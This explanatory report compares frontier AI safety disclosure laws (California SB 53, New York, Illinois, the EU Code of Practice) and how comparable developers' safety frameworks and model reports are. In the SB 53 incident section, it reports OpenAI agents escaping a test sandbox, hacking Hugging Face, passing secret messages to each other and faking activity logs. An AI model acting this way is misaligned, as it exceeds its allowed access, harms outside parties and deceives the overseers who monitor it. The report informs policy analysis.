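# Comparing AI developers' safety practices through mandatory public disclosure

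## What AI developers publish about safety, and what makes two reports comparable

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish two kinds of document about severe risks. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks from its models. These are risks of mass death or injury, or of very large economic damage, for instance from a biological weapon built with a model's help. A model report, also called a system card, model card or transparency report, accompanies a particular model and describes that model's uses, test results and safeguards.

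Until the end of 2025, developers in the United States published both documents by choice. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish them, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules of their own. One hope for such rules is that readers will be able to compare developers' safety practices. Publication alone is not enough for that, because two developers can describe the same practice differently or use the same term for different practices.

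### The framework and the model report

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has the oldest framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has chapters on governance, on a Frontier Safety Roadmap that lists the company's safety goals, and on Risk Reports that estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. Like most frameworks, the policy relies on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

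Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, is an example of a model report. Anthropic tested the model in several risk areas set out in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and concluded that Sonnet 5 "poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Readers need to consult the framework to learn what "very low" means.

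Some frameworks also specify what the model reports will contain. In its framework, OpenAI promises that for major deployments it will publish the scope of its testing, the results for each risk category it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model. It reserves the right to redact or summarize this information to protect intellectual property or safety, according to the passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores such policies.

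### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to write and publish frameworks. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

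Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is harder to establish whether the company follows it. *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated some signatories' frameworks as substantially implemented, but based these ratings on the companies' own survey answers. For other signatories, the Institute could record only that a framework existed and that the extent of implementation was unclear.

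Legislators then built on what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills with international rules and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This origin affects comparison because companies wrote the first frameworks separately, for their own models and without a common template. Even after SB 53 took effect, most risk management worldwide remained voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in February in *International AI Safety Report*.

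### The case for publication, and who would use it

Much of the reasoning behind California's law comes from a group of academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice in September 2024. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, start from the fact that developers know far more about their models' risks than anyone else. They give the example of tobacco companies, which stressed uncertainty in public while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. They also found AI developers opaque. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, the average was 47 percent for risks and 31 percent for the measures that reduce them.

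Bommasani and colleagues argue that if developers must disclose their safety measures and someone verifies the disclosures, a company that falls short of good practice will become visible and attract scrutiny, which gives every company a reason to do better. They call this a "race to the top". They want most of the information to go to the public, not only to a regulator, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. They endorsed no particular bill, but three weeks after they published, Senator Scott Wiener amended his bill, SB 53, into a disclosure law and credited their recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

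A race to the top needs benchmarking, which means comparing one developer's practices with those of its peers or with a common standard. In AI, "benchmark" usually means a standard test of a model's ability, but here benchmarking refers to comparing developers' conduct. Several groups could use these comparisons.

- Rival developers could look for safeguards that others have and they lack.
- Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build on someone else's model, need to know which safeguards come with the model and which they must add themselves.
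- Regulators have few inspectors and could send them where the published practices look weakest.
- Investors and insurers would want to price the risk of an accident or a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues expect developers with suspect safety practices to be the most exposed to litigation.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade body, shares this aim and argues that a more harmonized approach to frameworks would allow "meaningful comparisons" between companies' assurances about their models. It acknowledges that companies agree on the general structure of a framework but differ significantly in how they carry one out.

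### What accountants mean by comparability

Investors face a similar problem when they choose between two companies, and accountants have defined terms for it. The IFRS Foundation, which sets accounting standards used in much of the world, defines comparability as the quality that lets users "identify and understand similarities in, and differences among, items". It treats consistency, which means using the same methods for the same items, as a way to achieve comparability.

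Comparability is also different from uniformity. In the Foundation's words, "like things must look alike and different things must look different". A rule that forces unlike things into one format damages comparability as much as a rule that lets every company describe the same thing in its own way. IASB's *Comparability of disclosures* (2015), a staff paper from the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the Foundation's standards, gives the example of airlines. They all list "aircraft" among their assets, but one airline may fly freight and another passengers, or one long routes and another short ones, so their aircraft wear out at different rates and earn money in different ways. An investor can use the shared label to find the aircraft in each airline's accounts, but also needs to know how each airline uses them to make a comparison.

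The two halves of the definition conflict. Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so strictly insisting that like things look alike would put everything in a single category, while strictly insisting on showing differences would leave no categories at all. Standard-setters have to choose a point in between, depending on which differences matter to the reader's decision.

Two AI safety reports are comparable when a reader can tell differences in the developers' practices from differences in how they report them. The reports don't have to look the same. A developer whose model writes software and one whose model designs proteins should probably test for different dangers, and an identical checklist for both would hide that difference.

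### Five conditions for comparison

For safety frameworks and model reports, the definition comes down to five conditions. The examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | Two reports that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Both reports deal with the same items. | Developer A reports on cyberattacks and biological weapons, developer B on cyberattacks alone. |
| Definitions | The same words have the same meaning. | A calls a model "high risk" if it could help a beginner do serious damage, B only if it could help an expert. |
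| Measurement | Both developers use the same tests and units. | A lets its model try each task ten times and reports 60 percent success; B allows one try and reports 40 percent. |
| Timing | The results come from the same period and from a known version. | A tested the model it released in May; B tested a prototype the autumn before and then retrained it. |
| Verification | Someone other than the developer has checked the claims. | Both say their filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests; an outside laboratory measured A's figure, B's own staff measured B's. |

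Accountants treat timeliness and verifiability as qualities alongside comparability. They belong in this list because a reader who compares an old result with a new one, or a checked claim with an unchecked one, may mistake a difference in age or checking for a difference in safety.

Existing documents already fall short of each condition. On coverage, METR found that all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. The frameworks also cover different risks. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and Cohere's covers risks such as malware and illegal discrimination. These gaps are hard to interpret because a developer may follow a practice that its framework doesn't mention.

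OpenAI and Microsoft both have a risk level called "High", but each defines it for itself, and their scales have different numbers of levels. Definitions can also be unclear within a single company's policy. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described its threshold for AI research as AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer either to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers, which would be very different thresholds. Five weeks later, Anthropic (2026) settled on capabilities in version 3.1.

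Measurement depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do. A weak effort makes a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to elicit full capabilities. Developers also express their thresholds differently. xAI and Magic rely on quantitative test scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative levels because the science is young. *Global Comparability in Financial Reporting* identifies measurement rules as especially important to the comparability of company accounts, and there is no obvious reason why they would matter less for safety tests.

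Safety policies change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its published log of the changes helps, but comparing its policy with another developer's means little without a version number. Readers also need to know which model configuration produced a given result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards.

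Accountants consider a description verifiable if independent and knowledgeable observers could agree that it is faithful. A published policy passes this test easily because anyone can read it, but an outsider would need access to the model or the test records to check a statement that pre-release tests found no dangerous ability. Bommasani and colleagues add that a report on outside testing should disclose how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them and what it allowed them to publish.

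Not every reader needs all five conditions. A journalist who asks which developers have promised to halt development under some circumstances needs only coverage, definitions and a date. A hospital choosing between two models by their test results also needs measurement and verification. Comparing reports also takes time. The IASB staff noted that investors who compare many companies often rely on third parties to put the figures into a common form, and few deployers will have time to do this themselves for long safety documents.

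### What mandatory disclosure might do

Supporters of disclosure laws expect them to raise standards. When companies have to publish their policies, each company and its customers can see where its rivals do more. Publication also makes it easier to see when a company backs away from its commitments. Anthropic argued in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that SB 53 prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models grow more capable or competition intensifies. Disclosure is also useful even if companies do not change their behavior. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy while knowledge of the risks is still limited. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims.

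Skeptics expect lawyers to write the documents. The law firm ZwillGen has warned that misleading statements may bring civil liability under SB 53, which gives companies good reason to promise little and describe it vaguely. Anthropic's response to the law is consistent with this worry. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be. Separating the two may keep the more ambitious document from being weakened, but it may also mean that regulators can enforce only the weaker one. Anyone comparing Anthropic with a rival now has to decide which document to use.

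Skeptics of mandatory disclosure can point to tobacco as a precedent. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs that smoking might be hazardous, after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Every brand carried the warning, but smokers learned little of what the companies knew. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that replaces change. Bommasani and colleagues take this objection seriously and respond by recommending clear standards, public access and a plan for acting on what companies disclose.

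The two camps differ most over verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues against copying the law nationwide because it offers no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement instead relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, the group objects. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful about the law's design but agree that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The objection also applies to the optimists' own argument, because the race to the top that Bommasani and colleagues describe requires verified disclosures.

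Early evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who has the authority to decide.

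## California's SB 53: what must be published and what is left to the developer

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it the first state bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law. In the text of the statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

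SB 53 made reporting mandatory and standardized the topics of the reports but little of their content, so each developer still sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests. Before the final votes, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

### Which developers and risks the law covers

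SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and report on catastrophic risk, while smaller ones must publish only a basic report on each model. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill to address opponents' concerns.

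Outsiders can't always tell which companies these definitions cover, because SB 53 sets up no public register and many companies keep their training figures secret. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim plot well-known models against the threshold using data from Epoch AI, a research group. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who meets them. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in carrying out the law.

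The statute also defines catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
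- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

Information already available elsewhere in similar form does not count, nor does a fall in a company's share value. This gives every large developer the same minimum set of dangers to address. Developers may address other dangers, as Cohere does with illegal discrimination, but SB 53 does not require them to.

### The ten topics of a framework

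A large frontier developer must write and publish a framework, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. setting capability thresholds and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
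4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes
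10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

For each topic, developers must describe their approach, but the law sets no minimum standard for that approach. The committee's analysts read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that never hires outside testers could comply by disclosing that. Two developers could also address the second topic with very different thresholds for biological weapons.

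The list should still close some gaps in coverage. Some of the frameworks METR compared set no capability thresholds, a topic every large frontier developer must now address. The ten topics do not include conditions for halting development, so a developer can still leave them out.

A developer is legally bound by the commitments in its framework but can rewrite them without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the statute does not define "material".

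### What every model report must contain

A frontier developer must publish a model report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of these facts are easy to compare across developers, but they reveal little about safety.

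Large frontier developers must also include summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A cautious customer would most want to compare this information, but the law does not specify which tests to run, how many attempts to give the model or how to express the results. A developer could report that outside evaluators took part whether they had a month with full access to the model or a few days with a restricted version. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but does not require it.

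Developers can meet the reporting duty inside a longer document such as a system card. This saves them from writing a second report, but readers then have to find the required items among the document's other contents. The framework must also describe how the developer decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", so one company may publish a new report for an update that another would release without one.

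Developers may redact both frameworks and model reports to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers should therefore be able to see that something is missing, but they can't tell whether a rival that redacted nothing disclosed more or just wrote less.

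### How standardized and objective the reporting is

The five conditions for comparison show how much the statute settles.

| Condition | What SB 53 fixes | What each developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Ten framework topics and, for large developers, eleven items in a model report | How much to write on each, and what to redact on the permitted grounds |
| Definitions | "Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" | Capability thresholds, and when a model counts as substantially modified |
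| Measurement | Nothing | Tests, units, elicitation effort and the form of the results |
| Timing | Deadlines for model reports, framework reviews and notices of changes | When to test, and which version of the model |
| Verification | A ban on false or misleading statements | Whether to use outside evaluators, and how much access to give them |

The required frameworks, which Brookings describes as "standardized", must cover the same topics, but what developers write under each one is not standardized. The bill came closer to a common standard in mid-2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted developers to include their thresholds in every model report, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response. The final law requires only summaries of assessments and results. A reader would expect these summaries to mention a crossed threshold, but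 the law no longer explicitly requires it.

SB 53 requires neither particular tests nor a common format for reporting them. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wants a federal law that makes safety practices visible without locking in technical approaches that may not make sense over time. Models improve so quickly that a test written into law could soon be too easy to separate a dangerous model from a safe one, which is a strong reason not to prescribe particular tests. It is a much weaker reason to reject a common format, in which each developer would choose its own tests but state the model version, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

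A common format would probably need new legislation or voluntary agreement, because the statute gives no agency express power to write a template. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question.

### What the public sees and what only the state receives

A developer must publish a model report when it makes a model available to others. A model that only the developer's own staff use needs no public report, even if it is the company's most capable. Instead, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments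 public, but legislators removed that requirement. The public can read how a company says it manages risks from internal use, but not the results of its assessments.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. Readers will learn something about incidents across the industry, but they won't be able to check whether a developer with an impressive framework has fewer incidents than its rivals.

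Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents may also report dangers and violations to the Attorney General, and the law forbids retaliation against them. Their reports are confidential too, but anonymized summaries are due each year from 2027.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that showed how narrow the reporting duty is. The company had been testing its models' hacking ability with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. A state official told an Assembly hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a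 report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident concerns actual harm: deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, or damage on a catastrophic scale. Nothing like this happened at Hugging Face. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The official's conclusion is more debatable on this point, because METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state could still conclude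 that the deception did not show enough added risk.

The public learned of the incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED pointed out that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Under these rules, a developer that voluntarily discloses an incident can look less safe than one that stays silent. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to cover models still in training.

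### What developers published in response

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to judge partly because a framework needs no particular title, so a developer may write a new document or extend an old policy to cover the ten topics.

Anthropic wrote a new framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI already had a policy, the Preparedness Framework, and critics were still judging the company by it in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute noted fuller frameworks at several companies, but this does not show which companies expanded an existing policy and which wrote a new one.

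Anthropic's two documents probably have different legal force. The state can fine a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If that means only the document the company has named as its framework, Anthropic could depart from its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking this rule. It also would not have to justify changes to the policy within 30 days, although it does publish a log of them. But the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks, which arguably describes the Responsible Scaling Policy too. A court might have to decide whether the company's label or the document's content matters more.

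The ban on false statements applies to both documents because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. For example, Anthropic could not legally claim in its voluntary policy to run tests that it had never run.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the fair document to compare with a rival's legal framework when the question is what the state can enforce. The Responsible Scaling Policy is the better guide to what Anthropic aims to do. A rival that puts its legal duties and its ambitions in a single document takes on more legal risk, because the state could hold it to both.

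### Penalties and alleged violations

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. A large frontier developer faces up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under SB 53 itself for breaching their duties.

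SB 53 prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers are also liable for such claims about whether they follow their framework. Neither rule applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. This exception protects developers who make honest mistakes in a young science, but it also makes violations harder to prove, since the state may need internal records to show what the company knew.

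The requirement that developers follow their own frameworks most affects companies that treated their policies loosely. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and then violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. At the time, a company could violate its own policy without breaking any law on frameworks.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

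After the Hugging Face incident, critics raised a similar question about an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity and requires specified safeguards before development of such a model can continue. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the criteria, and Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. OpenAI said publicly that it needed stronger alignment, better protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests, but that does not settle whether the model was Critical. A company that writes its own threshold is also the first to judge whether a model has crossed it, and outsiders have to argue from the published definition and whatever facts the company releases.

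Attorney General Rob Bonta, who has powers that these critics lack, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knew about.

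These allegations closely resemble what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's title page instead cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, possibly because the state is asking for an injunction, a court order to change the company's conduct. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer violates its reporting duties or its own framework. A judgment under those other laws might not settle what SB 53 requires of a framework. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment, but its article *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), published on the day of the filing, included no reply.

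## How the rules of New York, Illinois and the European Union differ

California's SB 53 requires developers to cover the same list of topics, but it doesn't require common tests, a common format or an outside check. New York and Illinois copied most of its text, but New York also created an office that can demand further disclosures, and Illinois required annual audits. The European Union asks developers for far more detail than any of the three states, but most of that detail goes to a regulator rather than the public.

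### What the three states share

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, finds the same "core regulatory template" in the California, New York and Illinois laws. New York and Illinois use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and its definition of catastrophic risk. All three laws list the same ten framework topics and require the same eleven items in a large developer's model report. A developer can therefore write one framework, and one report per model, for all three states.

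New York and Illinois also copied California's gaps, so each developer still sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests.

### New York: an office that can ask for more

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This version, an amendment, replaced all the text the state had enacted the year before. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's finding on the need for mandatory disclosure.

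California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, a difference that may affect how much a framework reveals. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's briefing, treats the two states' frameworks as identical, and they probably are for a developer that already writes at length. The New York wording matters more for a developer that covers a topic in one vague sentence, because the state's attorney general could argue that the sentence isn't detailed enough, though the act doesn't define how much detail is required.

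New York also identifies the companies its law covers, which California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed. A company that believes it falls below the thresholds won't be on the list, but outsiders will be able to see that it is missing and ask why.

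The office can also write rules to implement the act, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The act's open-ended list of examples includes information about critical safety incidents and the delivery of frameworks to the office, but not a template for test results. On a broad reading, the office could require every developer to state the model version, the number of attempts and the active safeguards for each test it reports. A developer might object that the clause covers extra information, not the presentation of what the act already requires. Even so, no California agency has an express power that comes this close to letting it require a common format.

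New York's other changes help readers less. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the reports are confidential, and the office will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2028. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York does not require an audit.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit

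Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois will require model reports and registration with the state's emergency management agency starting January 1, 2027, and frameworks and audits starting a year later. During 2027, large developers will therefore have to summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, these companies will already have one, because California requires it.

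The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

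The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section of the act on frameworks, model reports and public statements. That section requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor must look at what the developer did as well as what it published. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

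The auditor then writes a report that covers:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact only on the grounds permitted for frameworks. The agency and the attorney general are also entitled only to the redacted copy, so the state relies on the auditor for anything the developer removes.

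The first audits can begin in January 2028, but the act sets no deadline for finishing one, so the first reports may not appear until well into that year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that roughly a year and a half remained to build up auditing expertise when the bill passed.

It will be easy to mistake a clean audit for a sign of thorough testing. Suppose developer A promises ten tests before each release and skips one, while developer B promises two and runs both. The auditor would record a deviation only for A, although A ran nine tests and B ran two. Readers need the audit to know whether each company's statements about itself are true, but to compare the companies they also have to compare their frameworks.

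Illinois also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their model reports in a machine-readable format, so that a program can collect them from every developer. The act doesn't specify field names or units. One company might write "biological risk: low" and another "CBRN: below threshold 2", and someone comparing them would still have to work out whether the two mean the same thing.

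### The European Union: more detail for fewer readers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The presumption depends only on this amount of computation, so a company with little revenue can fall under the rules.

The act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. The last has no counterpart in the three state laws.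 Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

For each of the four, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. The framework must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when the developer will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The American list of ten topics doesn't include conditions for halting, so this commitment fills a gap, although each company still writes its own criteria.

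The chapter comes closest to a common standard on measurement, though it doesn't prescribe particular tests. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, and they must have enough time to do so, which the chapter suggests means at least 20 business days in most cases. The EU's Model Report must give all relevant test results, explain the tasks, the scoring and how testers drew out the model's abilities, and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers may express their overall risk estimates as words, scores or probabilities, so even these reports won't be fully comparable.

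Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model. They are excused if they search early and find none, or if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already gone through the process.

Developers send the framework and the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office gets the framework unredacted within five business days of its approval. It gets the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer first sends an interim version. A developer may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. A developer must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

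The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The chapter doesn't specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so in practice the developer makes the first decision. Large developers in California don't have this choice. The AI Act itself requires a public summary of the content used to train the model, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes. The three state safety laws don't require this, but the summary contains little about safety.

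European readers may learn more from independent evaluators than from developers' own reports. After release, signatories must give these evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who ran the same test on several companies' models could publish a comparison that none of the companies' own reports provides.

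#### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, having said in 2025 that it would not sign because the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it can show compliance by other means. Its documents therefore need not follow the Code's structure, and even the AI Office may find them hard to compare with Google's.

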